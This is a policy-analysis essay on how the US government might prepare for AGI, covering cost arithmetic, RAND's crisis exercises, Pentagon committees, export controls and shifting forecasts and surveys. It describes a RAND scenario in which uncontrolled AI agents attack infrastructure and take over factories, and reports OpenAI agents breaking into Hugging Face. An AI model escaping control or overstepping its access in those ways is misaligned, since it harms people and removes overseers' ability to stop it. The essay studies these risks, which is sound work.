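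Some measures are useful even if AGI never comes, and that benefit should be subtracted from their cost. Suppose protecting the power grid from hackers costs 10 and saves 8 by stopping ordinary attacks. Only the remaining 2 is the cost of preparing for AGI. If the protection would also avoid 50 of harm from AGI, the chance of that harm needed to break even falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. If the ordinary savings covered the whole cost, the measure would be robust, meaning worth taking whether or not AGI arrives soon.

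Side effects can also raise the break-even chance. Suppose the national programme adds one percentage point to the chance of a war that would cost 5,000. This adds an expected cost of 50, which raises the programme's total cost from 100 to 150 and the break-even chance from 50 to 75 percent.

Both camps can accept this arithmetic, since both think preparation should cost little compared with the harm it prevents. They disagree about the numbers, and for most measures nobody has tried to estimate them.

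### Rehearsing the day after

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are among the least expensive ways to prepare. Each one simulates a meeting of the president's advisers, lasts two hours, needs no advance work and involves ten to 16 people. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The group hears the news and debates what to recommend, then debates again after an update on events. Notetakers record which judgements the advice depended on and what the players wished the government had.

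In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which Gregory Smith and colleagues at RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that the attack was carried out by AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

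The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that had just mobilised against China would find it very hard to ask for that help, so wrongly blaming China in the first week could ruin the response to a rogue AI the following week.

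The players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to harden the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The rest of their wish list was longer and more expensive, so although the two-hour exercise was cheap, acting on its findings may not be. The list included a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to Beijing. They also wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down the rest. That might require physical switches in products made abroad, and two groups discussed the security and civil rights problems this would raise.

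The sample was small and uneven. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former officials. One group was all officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts. The designers also chose a scenario in which AI escapes control, so the players' alarm isn't evidence that this is likely. The finding about blame is more valuable, since any large cyberattack of unknown origin would raise the same problem. A milder version arose in July 2026, when OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

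### What Congress has ordered so far

Congress has chosen mostly cheap measures. Senator Rounds's bill called the Pentagon's new committee the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By December, the compromise text described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and kept AGI among its subjects.

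The U.S. Congress named 13 members of the committee by office, including the second-ranking officer of each military service, and made the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs. The committee must meet at least once every three months and examine how advanced AI would affect commanders, how people could override it, what money and staff the Pentagon would need, and how to defend against adversaries' AI. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the committee's January 2027 report. The committee's legal basis expires at the end of 2027.

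It is unclear whether the committee has started work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026, three months after the deadline, that the Pentagon had set it up or held a meeting. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of public evidence proves little. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later.

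The advocacy group ARI supports the committee because "tomorrow's AI risks" need planning now. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), Senator Jim Banks wants the committee to examine China's security practices and what sabotage of the leading models might look like. He also asked the Pentagon to brief congressional staff within 60 days. Continued pressure from one senator might help the committee more than its legal status does.

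A similar body, the Pentagon's working council on responsible AI, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials said the responsible AI staff had been too busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, to organise meetings. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still unfinished. Most of the responsible AI division's posts were still empty in February 2026. That month, the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

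An unstaffed committee costs almost nothing, but it may also prevent almost no harm. If there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will use its plans, the expected harm it prevents falls by nine tenths. The break-even chance of AGI then rises tenfold, from 2 percent to 20 percent in the monitoring office example. The January report will be a fair test of the committee's value. A report with the budget figures and measurable goals the law requires would be much more useful than a survey of technologies that might lead to AGI.

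Congress also ordered the Pentagon to assess major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The Pentagon doesn't have to finish the testing framework until June 2027, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year. They also found that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year and isn't used only for research. A very powerful model that 50 people used for planning cyber operations could therefore escape assessment.

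Efforts to secure model weights have started with advice. According to Lawfare, the law calls for the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Writing the guidance costs little, but following it could mean isolating a company's networks, vetting its staff and slowing its research. Companies may not do so unless a contract or a law requires it.

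### Costs that budgets miss

Preparing for AGI can take up people as well as money. Horowitz and Kahn fear that AGI will divert resources from adopting today's AI, but there is little sign of this in the budget so far. Axios reports that the Pentagon's budget plan for fiscal 2026 allocated $13.4 billion to autonomous systems. An AGI preparation office of 20 people at $250,000 each would cost $5 million, or about 0.04 percent of that.

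Senior officials' time is much scarcer. According to Fortune (2026), the number of reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said that one of his would normally take 200 hours of staff time, though AI could draft it in five. If every report took 200 hours, 1,400 would occupy about 140 people full time for a year. One more report on AGI would add little to that load, but the same could be said of each of the other 1,400.

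In the best-documented case of crowding out, work on the chatbots of the day displaced the responsible AI council's work on using AI safely. This is the opposite of the displacement Horowitz and Kahn fear. Skeptics are right that attention is limited, but the Pentagon's record doesn't show that worry about AGI is using it up.

Preparation can also provoke a rival. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, starts with intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Those who put safety first wanted an understanding with China, even if the United States gave up some of its lead. Officials in Beijing would probably split similarly over an American programme of that size,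 and some might propose sabotaging it. A monitoring office is much less likely to provoke such a response, because governments expect others to watch them.

Officials who warn of a threat that never arrives may be ignored the next time they issue a warning. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, then stopped after reports that some of them had developed a paralysing nerve disorder. The decision was defensible at the time, but the next officials to recommend mass vaccination still had to answer for it. An emergency programme based on a firm prediction of AGI by 2028 would create a similar problem if AGI had not arrived by then. A small office that estimated the probability of AGI and revised its estimate each year would have less to retract.

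Official language is already making warnings about superintelligence harder to give. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office has a new name because of the president's September order, but the same mission. The change isn't evidence that the Pentagon is planning for AGI. But a warning about superintelligence may not sound urgent to an officer who associates the word with the office that supplies his software.

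AI companies could also end up steering the preparations. In the second half of Two Moonshots, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. The players had to judge whether the claim was true. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy rules, and some discussed giving the laboratories access to classified data. The prospect of such support would give a company a strong incentive to announce AGI early.

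The government can't easily avoid depending on the companies. Players in Robot Insurgency noted that most people who understand these models work in private firms, so a rapid analysis team might need the laboratories' help. Harrigan's amendment would send Pentagon staff to leading laboratories for at least 90 days at a time, which would teach them a lot but might also make them more sympathetic to the companies. The amendment would also require at least half of the technical staff working on AGI preparedness to have advanced training or equivalent experience in AI or computer science. That is a sensible protection, though the Pentagon would have to compete with the companies' salaries to hire them.

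### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Supporters can cite DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to June testimony to Congress by Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, while Nvidia sells millions.

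Opponents point to how little China lags in AI. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two to three months, and other estimates are a little longer. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, also in The Cipher Brief, gives three to six months for open Chinese models and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about seven months. It also quotes Carlos Perez, a security researcher, who says that China has models it doesn't release, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

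China might have caught up entirely without the controls, so a short lag doesn't show that the controls have failed. But if China can stay within seven months of the United States with about a fifth of America's AI computing power, tighter controls probably won't produce a lead of several years, at least while Chinese developers can still learn from American ones.

Enforcement is also weak. The House committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had built its systems at least partly on restricted American chips. Opponents can argue from this that the controls fail to stop some chips, and supporters that Chinese companies need the chips badly enough to evade the law. Both are probably right, which is a good argument for spending more on enforcement before adding new restrictions.

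The costs are easier to measure. When Washington restricted exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, the company took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and called the export controls a failure. His company's sales were at stake, but the customers it lost are now helping to pay for Chinese alternatives. China also retaliated in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the controls, by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment.

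Export controls on chips are an unusual hedge because the two camps value them for different reasons. An analyst who expects automated AI research soon wants to limit how many automated researchers China can run. One who expects ordinary progress may still want to limit how much AI China's armed forces can run, but has to weigh this against Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more than leading in it. If American chips became the standard abroad, selling them might help the United States more than withholding them.

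Some opponents would narrow the controls rather than abolish them. The Cipher Brief opinion piece argues for controls aimed at specific threats, with intelligence shared among allies such as Japan and South Korea. Harrigan's amendment would require the Pentagon to assess the controls for Congress every year, partly in secret. This would improve the debate, which now relies heavily on public benchmark scores and on statements by companies that buy or sell the chips.

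### A state programme and limits on development

A government would have to pay for most of a state-led programme before anyone knows whether AGI is close. The $200 billion in RAND's scenario is less than five months of what American technology firms have committed to AI, which The Cipher Brief puts at more than $500 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. Because those companies might reach AGI anyway, the programme's benefit would be only what the government added, such as better security, priority for electricity or the power to make companies pool their chips.

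That makes the 50 percent threshold in the earlier example look generous. The programme would do better if much of the money went on power stations and chip factories that were useful without AGI, and worse if it drew the best engineers out of companies that were making faster progress. Harrigan asks only for a study of the project's size, location, chain of command and defences against espionage. A study costs little, and supporters of a new Manhattan Project would at least have to put a price on it.

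Cass-Beggs and da Mota want scientists to define the capabilities beyond which a system could lead to a rogue superintelligence, and developers to get authorisation before building anything above that line. If AGI is decades away and the line is in the right place, nobody will reach it soon, and the limit will require little beyond the work of defining and checking it. If AGI is near, the limit could do great harm by delaying new medicines and economic growth, but that is also when it might prevent a catastrophe. Whether the limit is worthwhile therefore depends much less on the chance of AGI than on where the line is and whether other countries respect it.

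A general pause has major drawbacks in either case. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. On the same day, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. His objection is strong against a pause that binds only Americans, but weaker against the agreement between Trump and Xi that Sanders also wants, which would bind both countries. That agreement would need verification, though, and a threshold that inspectors could apply would be easier to negotiate than a halt to all advanced AI development.

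### What both camps can accept

Both camps have good reasons to accept a monitoring office, regular crisis exercises and better security for critical networks. Each would help with ordinary AI, hackers or a foreign attack, so a skeptic can support them without conceding anything about AGI. The burden would stay small only if the government assigned the work to people with time to do it. Two staffed offices would do more than a dozen committees, but the government may be heading toward many committees. Besides the Pentagon's committee, the White House has a new group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that cites The Wall Street Journal.

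Testing belongs on the same list, though the two sides may disagree about how long it should take. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "speed wins" and accepts some risk of imperfect alignment, according to Basumallik and colleagues. But wanting to move fast can also be a reason to test. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that a serious AI failure could turn Americans against AI, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned them against nuclear power. An army that wants its soldiers to use AI for the next 20 years can't risk many such failures.

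Both sides support securing model weights in principle, since nobody in the debate wants China to steal American models. They will disagree about who pays. A skeptic may reasonably say that companies should protect their own property, and a concerned analyst may reply that no company will spend enough to stop a foreign intelligence service if its competitors don't. Government contracts could settle much of this dispute by requiring the same protections from every supplier.

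Both sides of the debate over export controls want to know how much the controls slow China and what they cost, so better evidence could narrow the disagreement. A national AGI programme divides the camps more deeply. To support it, an analyst has to believe that AGI is fairly likely within a few years, that arriving first brings a lasting advantage, and that the government would add something companies can't.

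Whether analysts support limits on AI development doesn't depend only on which camp they are in. Aschenbrenner thinks AGI is near and considers a treaty fanciful, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AGI may be near and want a treaty. A skeptic who expects no company to reach a limit has little to lose from setting it, but would have to trust governments not to lower it until it covered ordinary software.

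## How views moved between 2023 and 2026

The evidence behind several of these disputes changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Some analysts changed their minds, a few of them twice. The people whose public views moved furthest were mostly AI forecasters and company leaders, while security analysts and officials more often kept favouring the same policies.

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Seven weeks later Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The comparison with nuclear war brought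 the subject to the attention of career deterrence specialists, though the statement included no mechanism or date for them to assess.

In 2022 and again in autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which the researchers gave this a 50 percent chance moved from 2060 to 2047. When Grace's team asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116. The change in wording moved the forecast by 69 years, compared with 13 years between the two surveys.

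The evidence about security analysts in those years is indirect. RAND started its AGI initiative nine months after GPT-4 came out, which suggests that the model had some effect. But the Biden administration first restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Several people who had served in that administration later told the journalist Graham Webster that key officials had thought AI was nearing a point that could give one country major military and economic advantages, and that some had thought AGI or a self-improving system might be close.

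The political scientist Henry Farrell, who quoted Webster in Programmable Mutter, called the outlook behind the controls a "New Washington Consensus" and summed it up in four claims: competition with China matters more than anything else, AGI is close, whoever reaches it first will probably win, and America's great advantage is its hold over advanced chips. Farrell doubted that AGI was close and thought the officials overestimated how well anyone can control a technology.

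DeepSeek's R1 model, released on January 20, 2025, challenged the last two claims by nearly catching up with OpenAI. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Amodei argued within days that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what the trend in efficiency predicted and that chip controls now mattered more, while opponents of the controls cited the same model as proof that they had failed. Neither argument has much bearing on when AGI will arrive, and the episode mainly changed the debate about how long a lead would last.

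Views on timing were moving for a different reason. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalled in January 2026 that, in early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, had led many people in the AI world to expect AGI soon. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, took out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". In March, he and his co-authors argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no country should try to monopolise superintelligence. He could have held both views at once, because a country can compete in ordinary military AI without seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

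Farrell had said that Jake Sullivan believed the four claims. A year later, in an essay with Feldman, Sullivan treated two of them as open questions, asking whether superintelligence was within reach and whether rivals could easily catch up. Perhaps Sullivan had become less certain, or perhaps Farrell, a critic, had made him sound surer than he was. Sullivan still defended the chip controls.

### The disappointment over GPT-5

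Eric Schmidt changed his mind more clearly than anyone else with influence in national security. He had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Farrell thought there was an excellent case that he was the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early twenty-first century. Earlier in 2025, Schmidt wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that AI as capable as the world's top scientists was coming, "likely by the end of the decade".

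That August, in *The New York Times*, he and Selina Xu wrote that it was uncertain how soon AGI could be achieved and that science had "yet to find a clear path to building intelligence that surpasses humans". They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public, and that the United States could fall behind China, which they saw as more interested in using existing AI.

Schmidt's view of timing changed, but it is less clear that he abandoned *Superintelligence Strategy*. He could still support its proposal to deter rivals by sabotage while expecting it to matter later than he once thought. His op-ed came out the same month as GPT-5. The model's lukewarm reception probably made the op-ed easier to publish, but the timing doesn't show that GPT-5 changed his mind.

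Wiblin says that AGI timelines lengthened in the second half of 2025 until they were longer than before the reasoning models. He suggests several possible explanations, including mood, confusion and surprising research results. Mood may account for some of the change, since GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected a leap, even though METR's measurement of it fit the existing trend.

The press exaggerated one reversal. By early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, had said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in his scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the revised outlook put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer 2034. But AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that news reports compared different kinds of numbers. Some also attributed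 to Kokotajlo dates based on his colleague Eli Lifland's assumptions.

The confusion was between a mode, the single most likely year, and a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, and 2029 and 2030 10 percent each, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50 percent. A reporter who compared last year's mode with this year's median would announce a three-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

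### Cyber-capable models, escaped agents and a report on Anthropic

In 2026 evidence of specific abilities such as hacking mattered more to security officials than evidence about general intelligence. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became known in April, and the US government took it seriously enough to put export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, the government had lifted the controls by July 1, after Anthropic added safeguards. In the article's headline, a security expert calls Anthropic's warnings about its own AI "pure hype".

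After the July break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the industry to slow down and the government to step in, according to the journalists Sanger and Volz. In September the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing toward superhuman systems while professing concern. Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same month. The letter and the resignation came from people who build AI, so they show alarm spreading among insiders but don't show that security analysts changed their views.

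Forecasters changed their views much more after METR's November 5 finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before than they had after the incidents. Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo said the intelligence explosion would apparently be "happening in 2027 after all". Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one METR reported about a 4 percent chance. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

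Other specialists went further. Mother Jones reported that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

These changes of mind aren't independent, so planners shouldn't count the forecasts as separate pieces of evidence, just as they shouldn't with overlapping benchmarks. Lifland and his colleagues named the METR report as their biggest reason. Cotra, who is married to Christiano, works at METR, though she didn't work on the report or see the unredacted version. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of her article about the report.

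METR takes no money from AI laboratories, but it depended on Anthropic for access, and one of the report's co-authors received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed the offer and has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw.

Anthropic's position also moved. In August it didn't yet believe that AI had doubled its pace of progress. By early November, in a filing for its sale of shares, it said it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. Under that definition, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the extra speed must plausibly come from AI rather than more computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks, based on METR's findings, that the company had already met the definition. METR's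 more cautious *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

OpenAI's figures, released later that month, are the best reason to hesitate. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving. If AI speeds up research wherever people use it heavily, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase. It may use AI less effectively than Anthropic does, or METR's doubling may partly reflect something particular to Anthropic or to the test. A forecaster who changed a forecast by three years because of METR's result should probably have reversed part of that change after OpenAI's.

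Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have updated months earlier on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, and that some are now overreacting. He still puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and he wants plans that work whether or not the crucial events come that year. This advice suits security planners better than any single forecast date, since a defence department can't rewrite its budget each time the median forecast changes.

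In late November Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. He urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable and to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. His post responded implicitly to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Its emphasis differs strikingly from that of his 2025 advertisement, though Meta competes with Anthropic and would gain time if everyone slowed down.

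### Who didn't move

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, rejected Coxon's warning within days. At a conference in Washington on September 10, 2026, he described a "doom loop" in which fears about jobs, data centres and the destruction of humanity had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He said the free market, cooperation within industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

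This explains why people are afraid but doesn't answer Coxon's claim that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything. Michael also had a quarrel with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer. He had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with the company, and said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies. He takes AI very seriously as a military tool, and like many skeptics he sees slow adoption as the danger.

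David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation meant to scare the public into accepting regulation. Jensen Huang blamed the cybersecurity industry. When asked whether he had any concern that AI could cause human extinction, Trump said, "No, I don't have any," and that his concern was losing to China. Kapoor, an independent skeptic, also kept his position through the autumn.

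Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, did not have to change his mind. He told Sanger and Volz that governments can respond to exponential change only too early or too late, and that the world had "missed its chance to be too early". His claim is premise 4 of the concerned analysts' argument. The premise doesn't imply that any response is better than none, since a badly chosen emergency measure can do harm.

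Serving officials' private views may have moved further than their public statements did. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI risks but didn't want to cross the president. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cyber defence agency in June, described "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives sometimes called Trump to complain about a possible policy, which was then changed or dropped.

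### Washington's response

In early summer 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary 30-day safety review for new frontier models. The review doesn't cover open models, which anyone can adapt and which Chinese companies release in large numbers. On September 29, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, consistent with the administration's preference that they regulate themselves. VOA reported that Trump and Xi agreed in the autumn on human control of military AI. Jay Clayton's group should report in early 2027.

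Congress reacted more to specific dangers than to AGI. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. After the Hugging Face incident, members of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. After Coxon resigned, Democrats proposed a select committee on AI if they won control of the next House. By late November Senator Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to go further, and Ansari wanted it to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

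Most of these steps would make sense to someone who thought AGI was decades away. The export controls on Mythos and the nuclear language address things AI can do or might soon be given to do. The government hadn't adopted a mandatory pause, a licensing system or a national AGI programme, the measures that divide the camps. Its actions therefore reveal little about which camp its officials belong to.

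### What 111 practitioners said

The best evidence on security practitioners' views comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST sent 350 invitations and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Eighty-seven percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. They answered in confidence, which matters if officials fear taking a position before the president does.

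| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI-like systems | 63 percent expect them by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035; superintelligence about five years later |
| Chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median 33 percent; the middle half ran from 15 to 75 percent; 87 percent said at least 10 percent |
| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | One in four said at least 10 percent |
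| Estimated catastrophe risk against the risk they would accept | 61 percent of those who answered both put the estimate at or above the acceptable level |
| Top-three threats to US security | Misuse by adversaries, 72 percent; automated disinformation, 51 percent; people gradually ceding agency to AI, 39 percent |
| Biggest gaps in defence | Speed of response, 59 percent; legal frameworks, 48 percent |
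| Whether operators could stop an agent that exceeds its limits | "Depends entirely on implementation", 48 percent; difficult or impossible, 26 percent |
| Nuclear use | 96 percent said a human must make the decision |

Most respondents agreed with the concerned analysts about timing but were closer to the skeptics about adoption. They thought the main obstacles to military AI were workers' skills, data and slow purchasing, and many called current systems unreliable. One said that companies' models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today", and another complained that the country was still "fighting the war of 2023". Respondents evidently didn't see slow military adoption as a reason to expect AGI later.

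The median estimate for loss of control was 33 percent, but respondents disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at 15 percent or less and another quarter at 75 percent or more, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that answers clustered at both extremes. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but a median of 33 percent doesn't support that. Most respondents also seem to think loss of control is survivable, since three quarters of them put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 below 10 percent.

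The 61 percent figure also includes people whose two answers were equal. It therefore groups someone who put both the risk and the acceptable level at zero with someone who accepted a 1 percent risk and expected a 50 percent risk.

The survey's main weakness is its sample, as IST acknowledges. IST recruited through professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others, so it probably reached too many people who already thought AI was important. Fifty-five percent of respondents gave technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, and 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. All were based in the United States. IST also didn't randomise the order of the answer options, and some of the sixteen people who answered in interviews may have given the answers they thought the interviewer wanted.

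The survey's result could have been quite different if everyone invited had responded. If everyone who completed the survey answered the AGI question, and only 40 percent of the other 239 people invited expected AGI-like systems by 2032, the share among all 350 would be about 47 percent instead of 63. Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins University noticed that answers about biological weapons also depended on who was asked. Seventy percent of respondents said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of such weapons, a higher share than she usually finds among people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories.

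The Future of Life Institute supported the survey as a partner. It organised the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions. The funding is a reason to read the survey's wording closely, though the choice of respondents probably affected the results more.

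### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what the world would look like in 2035. Forty-six percent expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between, according to Brandt and Segal in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

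Brandt and Segal think the two groups disagree about whether compute scaling will continue and keep frontier AI expensive, or new algorithms and chips will make it cheap. This disagreement isn't about AGI itself, but it bears on whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. The 54 percent figure doesn't establish a majority view, because even a random sample of 350 would have a margin of error of about five points.

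The experts agreed much more about governments. Only 5 percent expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right about accidents, the mild official reaction to the Hugging Face break-in suggests that change will require a worse incident.

### What only a repeated survey could show

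Each survey polled people only once, so neither can show whether views changed. IST's survey opened just after Mythos and closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so it can't show whether the summer's incidents or METR's November report changed any practitioner's mind. In that survey, 63 percent of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032, but the share might have been 30 percent in 2023 or 70 percent in early 2025, before GPT-5. Asking people now what they thought then wouldn't help much, because people tend to remember their past views as more accurate than they were.

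Public changes of mind are a poor measure of how views moved overall. People who change their minds dramatically write about it, while people who shift slightly or not at all seldom do, and some officials have reason to keep quiet. Counting the famous cases would therefore exaggerate how far forecasters moved and might miss changes inside the government entirely.

IST could track changes in views by asking the same 111 people the same questions again in spring 2027. If 20 had moved their AGI dates earlier and five had moved them later, the direction would be clear. Surveying 111 new people would be much less informative. The share expecting AGI-like systems by 2032 would have to change by about 12 percentage points to rule out chance, and a different mix of technology specialists could produce a change that large even if nobody had changed their mind. A second group, drawn at random from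 lists of serving officers and officials, would show how unusual the first group was.
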